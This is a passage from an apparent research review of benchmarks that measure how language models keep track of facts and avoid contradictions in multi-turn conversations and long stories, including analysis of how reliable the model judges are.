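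Kawada also reports that accuracy falls steeply with depth. For gpt-oss-120b with repair, it went from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. A simple calculation suggests that forgetting need not be the reason. The problems add about 1.7 constraints per turn, which makes about 17 by the tenth. If the model had an independent 94.8% chance of meeting each constraint, old or new, it would meet all of them

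0.948¹⁷ ≈ 40%

of the time at the tenth turn, and 0.948¹·⁷ ≈ 91% of the time at the first. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B, starting from its 6% at the tenth turn, predicts about 75% at the first, and the actual figure was 72%. Constraints in a puzzle aren't really independent, so this is a rough check. But a model that was no worse at old constraints than at new ones would produce much the same decline.

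A similar effect appears when a model has to meet several constraints at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes models that meet 45% of individual constraints but only 12% of complete sets. To separate forgetting from difficulty, an experimenter would have to give the same constraints both over several turns and all in one turn, which DRIFT-BENCH doesn't do.

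### One request in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues made this comparison on other tasks in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took 600 ordinary requests, such as writing a function, querying a database or solving a word problem, and split each into pieces. In one conversation, a simulated user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds over the following turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting has to change its answer to five.

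In the three main conditions, the model received the original request, the same request split into pieces and listed in one message, or one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance with the list was 95% of performance with the original request, so splitting and rewording the requests did little harm. With one piece per turn, performance fell by 39% on average. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 lost about as much as weak ones, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better. In a smaller experiment with two models, performance dropped even when the request came in only two pieces.

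Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times so they could measure a model's best performance separately from the variation in its results. The score in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did so in a particular conversation depended largely on chance.

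The researchers trace the losses partly to early answers. The models tended to propose a full solution before they had the necessary information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that solution in later turns. In an experiment that supports this, the user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of the conversation, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the same list at the start of a conversation. The latest message contained the complete list both times, so the remaining gap of 14 points probably comes from the earlier turns, including the model's own attempts. This resembles a stale state, except that the model made up the outdated information.

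Laban and colleagues scored solutions but didn't count contradictions. Some of the wrong solutions would qualify as drift, such as an answer of three hours that ignores the melting, but others may be mistakes in code or arithmetic. Many real users would also object to a wrong assumption, and the simulated user in the study never did.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found the same problem in GPT-5.2, a newer model. With the pieces in a more natural order, its score on four of the tasks fell from above 90% to 48.5%. They argue that models misread what the user wants and don't simply forget facts. A memory system that stored facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while having a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request raised it to 73.9%.

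This is good evidence against simple forgetting, but it doesn't establish their own explanation. The rewritten request also leaves out the model's earlier attempts, which Laban and colleagues had already identified as a cause of the loss. Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't close the gap because the necessary information is missing from the conversation. Information may often be missing from real conversations, but in this test the user reveals all of it by the end. Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) closed between 75% and 100% of the gap on the word problems by training five small models to wait for missing details and to answer as they would have answered a single complete request.

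Later results vary between models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Most still did worse when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents that use software tools, and they scored 2 to 16 points lower on a second follow-up request than on the opening request. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on both requests, falling from 74.7% to 68.6%. The marking may explain some of the decline, because the judge couldn't see tool results from earlier requests and may have penalised correct answers that relied on them.

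## Contradictions in stories that models write

Three benchmarks from 2026 count errors in stories that models write. In ConStory-Bench, the model writes a long story alone. In NCP-Bench, it narrates a game for a player who tries to derail the plot. In WSE-bench, it continues a story for up to 20 steps, and the player's attempts follow a fixed schedule.

### Errors per 10,000 words

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts supply only a premise, such as a small-town dog that needs a strict diet. Others add an opening, a plot outline, or a fixed beginning and ending. A language model then searches each story for 19 types of error in five categories. The split between the last two columns of the table is not from the paper.

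| Category | Types that concern an entity's state | Other types |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | being in two places at once | dates, durations, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | memories, knowledge, changing skills | abilities a character fails to use |
| World and setting | geography | broken world rules, broken social norms |
| Facts and details | appearance, names, quantities | |
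| Narrative and style | | perspective, tone, style |

Eight of the 19 error types concern what is true of a person, place or object. In one story, Dorian has blue eyes, but later his eyes match his twin's emerald ones. A joke at a funeral or a forgotten subplot may be bad writing without being a contradiction. The headline rates combine all 19 types. Of the 21 systems in the main results, 15 had their highest error rate in facts and details, and the other six in timeline and plot.

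For a story with e errors and w words, the rate is

e ÷ (w / 10,000)

and a model's score is the average over its stories. GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest score, 0.113. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520, and the highest score was 3.664, for LongAlign-13B, a small model trained to handle long texts. GPT-5's stories were about 9,000 words long, so it made roughly one detected error in every eleven stories. The real number is probably higher, since the checker found only 55% of the errors that the researchers planted in a set of test stories.

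GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were much shorter, at about 1,200 words. Dividing by length therefore gave GPT-4o a score of 0.711, six times GPT-5's.

The score also depends on how errors are averaged. To illustrate the measure, Li and colleagues divide the total errors in five stories by the total words, and 6 errors in 32,800 words gives 1.83 per 10,000 words. Their formula instead requires averaging the five stories' separate rates, which gives 1.43 because an error-free story of 800 words then counts as much as a story of 10,000 words. Short stories can also raise the average, since a single error in 500 words is a rate of 20. About nine in ten of LongAlign-13B's stories were under 1,000 words. Dividing its total errors by its total words gives about 1.2 per 10,000, a third of its published score. MiniMax-M1 would be the worst system by that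 calculation, at about 2.6.

The benchmark's second score ranks the models on each prompt by w ÷ (1 + e), where w is the story's word count and e is its number of errors, so that a model can't do well just by stopping early. An error-free story of 4,000 words ties with an 8,000-word story that contains one error. LongWriter-Zero, which wrote over 13,000 words on average, ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro despite having more than twice its error rate. However, the formula rewards length, and a long story may have little happening in it.

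### Where the errors fall

Errors increased roughly in proportion to story length, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a little surprising, since the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of words. Either the models avoid a larger share of possible conflicts in longer stories, or the checker misses more errors.

The contradictions were often far from the facts they contradicted. For conflicting geography, the average distance was 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. It was 30% for conflicting dates and only 5% for confused narrative perspective. In six of the seven types for which Li and colleagues report positions, the contradiction appeared on average between 34% and 49% of the way through the story. If the two conflicting passages were placed at random, the later one would be 67% of the way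 through on average. The contradictions the checker found were therefore earlier than expected by chance, which again could mean that it missed some late ones.

The researchers also measured how uncertain two Qwen3 models were about each next word. Uncertainty was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole, and they conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly". The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because passages with errors tend to contain names, dates and numbers, which may be harder to predict even when they are right. Comparing them with correct passages of the same kind would be more informative.

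### The same formula on newer models

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports that the released code for ConStory-Bench counts how many types of error a story contains, not how many errors. A character whose eye colour changes five times adds one to the count. Because a story can have at most 19 types of error, a 100,000-word story can score no higher than 1.9 per 10,000 words, however many times it contradicts itself.

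Wan and Chen also found that judges report too few errors in very long stories. For an early version of their writing system, reported errors per word fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000, so a story five times as long had only 1.8 times as many reported errors. To correct for this, they had the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against the whole story and report only contradictions that surfaced in those words. By this measure, the rate didn't rise noticeably between 10,000 and 100,000 words for their finished system, which keeps a record of characters, past events and unresolved promises.

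Their rates are much higher than the original benchmark's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing stories of about 9,400 words in one go, scored 6.2 when they counted types of error and 9.3 when they counted every error. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4 and 8.0. Counting types, this newer OpenAI model's rate was nearly 50 times GPT-5's on the original benchmark.

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a third study, makes it unlikely that the models themselves caused the difference in scores. It gave several models 20 of the original prompts with shorter target lengths and followed the original scoring. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.07 on stories of about 4,500 words. The difference between this and the same model's score of 6.2 probably comes mostly from the judging and the prompts, although the stories also differed in length.

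Their results also show how unstable rates from small samples are. Grok-4-Fast's rate fell from 1.39 at 3,000 words to 0.48 at 6,000, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.47 to 1.20. With 20 stories of 3,000 words, each additional error raises the rate by about 0.17, so Qwen3-32B's 0.47 represents about three errors. GPT-5.4-nano made no detected errors at the shortest length, but this is weak evidence of how often it would make one in 2,000 stories.

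### A narrator and a difficult player

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, created NCP-Bench from the synopses of 100 films. Each game starts with a ledger of about 17 facts, a list of about 15 plot steps and about 12 commitments, such as a rule that a betrayal must come after an alliance. A turn works like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the role of the player, attempts something awkward, such as accusing a character before there is any evidence or skipping to a later part of the plot.
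2. The model being tested narrates what happens, in at most 150 words. Its prompt includes the current ledger, the commitments and its earlier replies.
3. An auditor, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the reply conflicts with a fact or a commitment, or ignores what the player did. It then checks any conflict a second time.
4. A confirmed conflict ends the game. Otherwise the auditor adds new facts to the ledger, retires outdated ones, and the game goes on for up to 100 turns.

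In the game based on *Alien*, the ledger placed the captain, Dallas, on the bridge. The narrator then described him standing in a doorway and added, "He's not on the bridge," without explaining how he had got there. Counting this as a contradiction is strict, since a reader could assume that he had walked. A clearer contradiction occurred in an Indiana Jones game, where a fully inflated raft appeared deflated in the next scene.

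Ma and colleagues suggest that models fail partly because they have to reconstruct the world state from the conversation on every turn. In this benchmark, however, the narrator's prompt contained the current facts. A narrator that moves Dallas off the bridge without explanation has failed to use the facts it was given, much like the models that broke constraints stored in Kawada's ledger.

GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its games still free of conflict after 20 turns. Of the 600 games across six models, only 3.5% reached turn 100. Fact conflicts occurred in 40% to 68% of games, depending on the model. The last column of this table is not in the paper but follows from the other figures:

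| Narrator | Average turns | Plot progress | Games with a fact conflict | Fact conflicts per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 3.5 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 8.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 22.9 |

A conflict ends the game, so the share of games with a fact conflict doesn't show how soon the conflict came. Fact conflicts occurred in 68% of Qwen3-235B's games and 66% of Kimi-K2.5's, but Kimi-K2.5 had more than five times as many per turn.

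Turn counts are also hard to compare because models tell different amounts of the story per turn. GPT-5.2 ranks first by turns survived but last by plot progress, and Kimi-K2.5 got slightly further through the plot in three turns than GPT-5.2 did in 33. In the *Iron Man* game, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and completed one of 13 plot steps. Every other model was also credited with at least one step in that game, even after only two turns, so models may get the first step almost automatically. If so, a narrator that never advanced the plot would score about 7% on plot progress across the 100 films, not far below GPT-5.2's 9.9%. Much of GPT-5.2's lead in turns may therefore come from telling less of the story per turn.

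The progress figures are rough, however. GPT-4o-mini's progress ranged from 7.7% to 16.6% across three auditors, a wider spread than the one between the six models.

In one session of the *Iron Man* game, a human author narrating against the same kind of player avoided the trade-off, getting through all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict. In a separate session, a human narrator who aimed only to survive lasted the full 100 turns and covered five steps.

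### Friendlier players and added memory

To find out how much of the difficulty came from the player, Ma and colleagues reran GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player. They also tested HiAgent, a system built on GPT-4o-mini that summarises earlier events into a layered memory. GPT-5.4-mini was the auditor in all three conditions.

| Condition | Average turns | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player ignored |
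|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial player | 22.2 | 60% | 26% | 13% |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 56% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial player, HiAgent | 30.1 | 59% | 4% | 38% |

Fact conflicts fell from 2.7 per 100 turns with an adversarial player to 1.2 with a cooperative one, so the adversarial player accounted for more than half of the risk per turn. The share of games with a fact conflict fell only from 60% to 56%, because the cooperative games lasted twice as long. Even with cooperative players, 81 of the 100 games ended in a conflict.

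Memory nearly eliminated conflicts with the plot commitments, and fact conflicts fell from 2.7 to 2.0 per 100 turns. But HiAgent ignored the player's actions much more often, and the rate more than doubled, from 0.6 to 1.3 per 100 turns. Only part of the increase can be explained by games that no longer end with one kind of conflict having more time to end with another. Ma and colleagues think the summaries blur the details of what the player has just done. Plot progress barely changed.

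### Stories that stop early

In WSE-bench, by Chen and colleagues, some stories end before anything has gone wrong, and the measurement has to account for them. The benchmark has 42 starting situations, each with five characters, one of whom the player controls. Fourteen come from a game set in a Chinese city in the year 1100, 14 from a simulated American-style town called Smallville, and 14 from the openings of seven plays, including *Hamlet* and *A Doll's House*. Each of 12 models continued every situation with each of 12 agent designs, producing 6,048 trajectories of up to 20 steps.

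Judges found a contradiction in about 15% of the stories by six leading models and 17% of those by six Qwen models. The two rates are hard to compare because many of the Qwen stories ended after a few steps, which left fewer chances for a contradiction. They nearly always ended early for technical reasons, such as output in the wrong format.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study, allows for this. At each step, it counts only the stories that are still running and have not yet contradicted themselves. Suppose there are ten stories of three steps each, and four of them crash after the first step:

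| Step | Stories still under observation | First contradictions | Share that pass this step | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 90% × 4/5 = 72% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 72% × 3/4 = 54% |

In general, if dₖ of the nₖ stories under observation at step k contradict themselves for the first time, then the estimated share still free of contradiction after step t is

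S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

The four crashed stories count as evidence about the first step only. Treating them as consistent to the end would give 70%, and treating them as failures would give 30%. Discarding them would give 50% but lose their evidence about the first step.

The method assumes that the stories that crashed would otherwise have contradicted themselves about as often as the rest. If complicated stories are more likely both to crash and to contradict themselves, 54% is too high. The estimate also becomes unreliable when few stories are left. At the third step above, a single contradiction lowers the curve by 18 percentage points.

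WSE-bench's Consistency score is the average height of the curve, which would be 72 in this example. If every story stops before step 20, the main version of the score carries the last value forward, which can inflate the score of a model that fails early. A stricter version uses zero for the missing steps. The two versions agree for 119 of the 144 combinations of model and design, and most of the differences involve Qwen models with few stories left at later steps.

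### Scale, planning and memory

GPT-5.6-sol had the highest average Consistency, 99.0, and produced 97.6% of the planned steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score for Richness, which measures how much the story develops, but was less consistent and stopped early more often.

Chen and colleagues studied the effect of size in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each doubling in size added about 19 percentage points to the share of planned steps that a model produced. The evidence that larger models were also more consistent is much weaker, because consistency rose unevenly across much of the range and the estimates for the smallest models are based on very few late steps.

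The 12 designs come from three choices. The simplest has one agent that decides what everyone does and writes the story. Alternatively, a second agent proposes actions for all the characters except the player's, or each of these characters has its own agent. Any of the three can also have a planning step before the narration, a structured memory updated after it, or both. For the six leading models, the average effects in points were:

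| Change | Steps produced | Consistency | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for the other characters | −4.1 | −3.2 | +9.2 |
| A separate agent for each character | −7.5 | −2.7 | +14.6 |
| Planning | −5.5 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Memory | −14.1 | +0.3 | −2.4 |

The effect of memory on Consistency is too small to distinguish from zero. Every design also gave the model the complete text of the story, so the memory added no new information, and the result doesn't show that memory is useless. Memory did add a step that could fail, and failed updates prevented 12,672 later story steps, about a tenth of all those planned. Among the leading models, the share of planned steps completed fell most for GLM-5.2, by 50 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 27. It fell by no more than 3 points for any of the other four.

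A shorter test would have missed many of the contradictions. In the leading models' stories, 56% of the first contradictions came after step 10, compared with 37% in the Qwen stories. Among the contradictions that judges agreed on, conflicts about time were the most common. Conflicts about identity and relationships tended to come early and contradict the starting situation, while conflicts about a character's condition or the state of the world more often contradicted something the model had written.

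### Worlds taken from published plays

Chen and colleagues expected more contradictions in the worlds based on plays. A model trained on *Hamlet* might return to Shakespeare's plot after the new story has departed from it, for example by treating a living character as dead. They call this prior-canon interference.

The results don't support the idea. Average Consistency was 83.5 for the plays, 82.1 for the Chinese city and 78.1 for Smallville, and the differences between the plays and the other two were within the margin of error. The first contradiction came at around step 10 in all three groups. Leaving out any one play made little difference. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of world from that of its language, because the city stories were in Chinese, the Smallville stories in English and the plays in four European languages.

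The test also misses the mildest form of interference, in which a model returns to Shakespeare's plot without contradicting anything in the new story. The model has relied on general knowledge instead of developing this particular situation, but the judges have no contradiction to report.

### Consistency and development

A model can keep a story consistent by writing one in which little changes. If Mara holds a key for twenty scenes, the model has no changes to track, but if the key changes hands in every scene, the model must keep track of who has it and where it is through twenty changes.

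To score development, WSE-bench's judges count new events, changes in characters or relationships, and additions to the world, ignoring repetition and padding. The score is

Richness = 100 × √(Q × B)

where Q reflects how often new developments occur and B how varied they are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A story with many developments of one kind scores lower than one with equally frequent but more varied developments. A development that contradicts earlier events still counts here and loses points only under Consistency.

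For some models, Richness rose as Consistency fell. Planning raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Richness by 12 points and lowered its Consistency by 12, and it raised GLM-5.2's Richness by 9 points and lowered its Consistency by 13. But giving each character its own agent raised GPT-5.6-sol's Richness by 14 points with almost no change in Consistency (+0.4). Grok-4.3 wrote comparatively uneventful stories, with an average Richness of 40.8 against DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 68.0, and each of its designs scored lower on both measures than some other combination of model and design. A lack of development can therefore hide poor tracking, but the stories by GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model, developed further without becoming less consistent, at least over 20 steps.

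### Why the three rates have no common scale

| | ConStory-Bench | NCP-Bench | WSE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 0.113 errors per 10,000 words (GPT-5) | 42% of games free of conflict after 20 turns (GPT-5.2) | Consistency of 99.0 over 20 steps (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| What counts as a failure | 19 types of error, including style | conflict with a fact, a plot commitment or the player's action | contradiction of an established fact |
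| After the first failure | counting continues | the game ends | the score ignores later failures |
| Who else shapes the story | nobody after the prompt | a player looking for weaknesses | a fixed schedule of choices |

Even in the same units, contradiction rates from NCP-Bench and ConStory-Bench can't show how much better one model tracks entities than another, because the tasks differ. GPT-5.2 had 1.2 fact conflicts per 100 turns in NCP-Bench. Replies have at most 150 words, so this is at least 0.8 conflicts per 10,000 words, about seven times GPT-5's rate in ConStory-Bench. The true gap is wider, because the ConStory-Bench figure also includes errors of tone and style. But GPT-5 was writing freely, while GPT-5.2 had to answer a player who kept trying to break the story.

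A "turn" in NCP-Bench also differs from a "step" in WSE-bench. A WSE-bench step contains a passage of story, often with several characters acting, and its player chooses from options that the model wrote. The two benchmarks use different judges, which have different error rates.

### Storytelling games in everyday use

The benchmarks keep the whole story, or all of the narrator's replies, in the model's context, but commercial games often can't. AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which players type what they do and a model continues the story. According to AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?*, the game combines story text with instructions and notes to make each prompt, and when a story becomes too long, it usually cuts the oldest parts. The model then seems to forget details that are missing from its prompt. Such contradictions are evidence of how the game builds prompts, but only weak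 evidence of how well the model tracks the text in its prompt.

In February 2025, a player of a text game described such a contradiction in *problem with keeping track* (Nivaeli, 2025). The player was exploring a shop, survived an ambush and negotiated peace, "and then suddenly I was in a laboratory". The game's developer replied that the default memory held only about 2,000 characters and suggested a model with room for more. The diagnosis is plausible, but neither of them reported testing it.

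Some mistakes occur even when no earlier text is missing from the prompt. *Playing AI Dungeon*, a guide from the game's developer, Latitude, warns that once the name Bob appears in the text, the model is more likely to give it to other characters. The guide recommends putting important facts in a memory field that always stays in the prompt, but says this doesn't always work. When it fails, the guide advises players to generate the passage again, reword the memory or correct the story by hand.

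Players who follow this advice remove contradictions from the story, so a researcher who collected finished adventures would undercount them. Forum complaints overrepresent contradictions, because people rarely post about scenes without them. Neither source records how many scenes a player went through, so researchers can't calculate a contradiction rate from either.

Developers are still working on the problem. Friends & Fables' *Memories V2* (2025) announced changes to an AI game master's short-term and long-term memory, including a tighter focus on the most important details of each event. This is risky because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. A key that seems incidental in the first session may open a door in the tenth, and by then the summary may no longer mention who has it.

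## How reliably contradictions are detected

Stories written by language models have no answer key, and another language model, the judge, usually checks them for contradictions. The judge has to track the same entities through the same changes as the writer, so its own tracking errors affect the measured contradiction rate. It will miss a contradiction about an object it has lost track of, or report a false one if it overlooks a character's move to another place.

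### Comparing sentences in pairs

The early detectors came from research on chatbots. Dialogue NLI, which Welleck, Weston and colleagues published in 2019, is a collection of sentence pairs from chatbot-style conversations, labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier trained on such pairs can reject a reply in which a chatbot denies having any pets after mentioning its dog. For DECODE (2021), Nie, Williamson and colleagues had people write replies that contradicted something earlier in a conversation. Classifiers that compared the reply with each earlier turn separately worked better on new kinds of conversation than classifiers given the whole conversation at once.

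Pairwise comparison suits facts that stay the same but works badly for facts that change, such as the location of a key. A classifier given only "the key is in the red box" and "the key is in the blue box" will label them a contradiction, even if the key was moved in between. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) ran a sentence-pair classifier on short stories, half of which contained a planted inconsistency. It classified 53% of the stories correctly, barely better than guessing. When it also had to identify the conflicting sentences, it scored 0.04, while a program that always answered "no error" scored 0.50.

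### Facts with periods of validity

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FACTTRACK*, separate change from contradiction by recording when each fact holds. Suppose Mara puts the key in the red box, Tom moves it to the blue box, and Mara then takes it out of the blue box. Let these events occupy positions 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 on a timeline. FactTrack processes the third event in four steps:

1. *Decompose the event.* A language model lists the pre-facts, which hold until the event starts, and the post-facts, which hold once it ends. The pre-fact is "the key is in the blue box" and the post-fact is "Mara has the key".
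2. *Determine the periods of validity.* By default, the pre-fact holds at every time up to position 5. But Tom's move had the pre-fact "the key is in the red box", which held until position 3. The two conflict, so "blue" now covers only the period from 3 to 5.
3. *Detect contradictions.* The system compares "blue" with the post-facts of earlier events. Mara's first action made "red" true from position 2, and Tom's move ended it at 4. FactTrack reports a contradiction only if both facts hold at the end of the earlier event (2) and at the start of the later one (5). "Blue" doesn't reach back to 2 and "red" doesn't last until 5, so it reports nothing.
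4. *Update the world state.* "Mara has the key" holds from position 6, which ends the period in which the key is in the blue box.

Without Tom's move, "red" holds from position 2 onwards and "blue" holds at all times up to position 5, so they conflict at both checkpoints. FactTrack reports the pair, and a writing system can then revise the event.

The evidence that this works is mixed. Lyu and colleagues ran FactTrack on 90 story outlines and had GPT-4 score the pairs it reported as contradictory from 1 (no problem) to 5. With Llama 2 as the underlying model, a random sample of these pairs averaged 1.84, compared with 1.45 when the same model compared events directly and 1.42 for random pairs, so most reports were not clear contradictions. In a separate test, ignoring the periods of validity lowered the average only from 2.41 to 2.38, although they call this component critical. Leaving out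 the decomposition into facts lowered it more, from 2.60 to 2.36.

About half of the documents in the ContraDoc dataset contain contradictions. When asked directly, GPT-4o mini found 5.6% of the contradictory documents, and 89% of its reports were right. FactTrack found 63%, but only 53% of its reports were right. Reporting documents at random would be right about half the time.

GPT-4 did the scoring because human labelling had failed. Annotators had half an hour per outline, which was too short, and some cheated by using GPT-4.

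### Judges that must quote both passages

Newer benchmarks mostly have a general-purpose model read the text and give evidence for any contradiction it reports. In ConStory-Bench, by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini searches each story for passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and records both quotations, their positions and the reason for its judgment. In WSE-bench, a judge has to identify both claims and the missing change that would explain the difference between them.

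When the judge quotes the two conflicting passages, a person can check the reported contradiction without searching the whole story. The quotations are less useful for checking whether the story reconciles the passages, which is the question FactTrack addresses, because the reconciling sentence could be anywhere between them. They also don't help find contradictions the judge missed.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

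Two figures describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real contradictions that it reports. Specificity is the share of consistent passages that it leaves alone. If T is the true share of contradictory passages, the judge reports

observed rate = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 5% of passages contain a contradiction, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 2,000 passages, 100 are contradictory, and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 1,900 consistent passages, or 95. The observed contradiction rate is 175 in 2,000, or 8.75%, and 54% of the flagged passages are false positives. False positives outnumber correct detections because there are 19 times as many consistent passages as contradictory ones.

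Solving for T gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

T = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 5%.

A second check can remove false alarms, but it also loses real contradictions. If the judge in the example re-examined every report, and its second round of mistakes were independent of the first, it would keep 64 of the 80 real ones and about 5 of the 95 false ones. The observed rate would then be 3.4%, which is below the true rate instead of above it. A model tends to repeat its mistakes when asked the same question twice, so a second check probably has a smaller effect in practice.

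False alarms matter most when a single reported contradiction ends the game. A judge with 95% specificity per turn would end 64% of perfectly consistent games within 20 turns.

### How accurate the judges are

For WSE-bench, Chen and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three judges with human labels on 120 stories. Accuracy was 85.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.3% to 90.1%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 82.0%. They sampled the stories from 2,447 on which no judge had been uncertain, so the sample leaves out some of the hardest cases.

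These figures aren't enough to correct the benchmark's rates. A balanced accuracy of 82% means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 164%, but many combinations do. The judges reported a contradiction in about 16% of all the stories. If the validation figures applied to all of them, the true share would depend heavily on the combination:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | True share of contradictory stories |
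|---|---|---|
| 86% | 78% | 3% |
| 90% | 74% | 9% |
| 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 100% | 64% | 25% |

The judges also disagreed about what was wrong. In 34% of the stories that a majority called contradictory, no two judges put the first contradiction in the same category, such as time or identity.

Ma and colleagues tested how much the rates in NCP-Bench depend on the auditor. With GPT-4o-mini as the narrator, fact conflicts ended 60% of games according to GPT-5.4-mini, 64% according to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67% according to GPT-5.2. The three differed more on broken plot commitments (26%, 32% and 41%). Similar totals don't prove the auditors are right, since all three are language models and may miss the same contradictions.

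Human experts then reviewed 100 results and disputed four fact conflicts, all borderline cases about whether something had changed. Since there were 60 to 67 fact conflicts per 100 games, about 94% went undisputed. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare in NCP-Bench, whose auditor works from a ledger and checks every conflict twice. The paper doesn't report how many conflicts the auditor missed. Missed conflicts would make games look longer and narrators more reliable than they are.

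ConStory-Bench has the most detailed test. Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The benchmark's checker found 550 of them, and 88.4% of its reports matched a planted error. Two professional web novelists found only 171. They were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their score reflects fast reading more than what a careful editor would find. Their misses also show a risk in using human labels as the standard, since a judge that finds a contradiction the annotators missed appears to be wrong.

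The checker's 88.4% precision implies that about 72 of its reports, or 0.36 per story, matched no planted error. In the main benchmark, which had no planted errors, it reported 0.27 errors per story for the same Qwen3 model, so the unmatched reports may be the same kind that it produces for ordinary stories. If they are false alarms, most of that model's published errors could be false alarms too. But they may be real mistakes that the model made without being told to, in which case the checker's precision is higher than 88.4%. Settling this would require reading the unmatched reports. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the checker can't distinguish an error from a deliberate surprise.

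### What models notice as readers

Ahuja and colleagues tested contradiction detection as a reading skill. They took a fact from the first act of a published story, had a model rewrite the story with that fact changed, and joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In their example, Watson's wounded arm becomes a wounded knee. At least three people checked each edited story, and 207 of about 300 passed. The final test combined these with 207 unedited stories, for a total of 414 stories averaging 731 words.

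The models tested all date from early 2025 or before. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 76% of the stories correctly, and most others scored between 50% and 71%. Nine English students also averaged 76% on a sample of 50 stories. On longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model score was 61%. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and o3-mini's accuracy on the longer stories fell from 53% at its lowest reasoning setting to 45% at its highest.

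The mistakes models make when detecting contradictions resemble entity tracking failures. Models miscounted the characters who were still alive and misjudged how much time had passed. They also mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction and magic in a fairy tale for an error. People reported fewer false contradictions than models did but missed more real ones.

Ahuja and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model call to verify each finding, to look for errors in modern retellings of the same tales. This system reported errors in 14% of the originals and in 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on which model wrote them. Its accuracy on the test was 74%, so if the originals contain no errors, its specificity is 86% and its sensitivity about 62%. The correction formula then gives a true rate of (0.27 + 0.86 − 1) ÷ 0.48, or about 27%, for the retellings with an observed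 rate of 27%, and about 81% for those with an observed rate of 53%. These estimates assume that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has shown.

Specificity also varied with the material. The same system reported errors in 31% of a second set of published fairy tales, which served as the comparison for model-written summaries.

A model can register that something is wrong in a story and still rate the story well. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from a psychology experiment. Each pair contains two versions of a story that differ only in an early passage, and a later sentence fits one version but not the other. For example, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions of one story, but only one version establishes earlier that she is a vegetarian.

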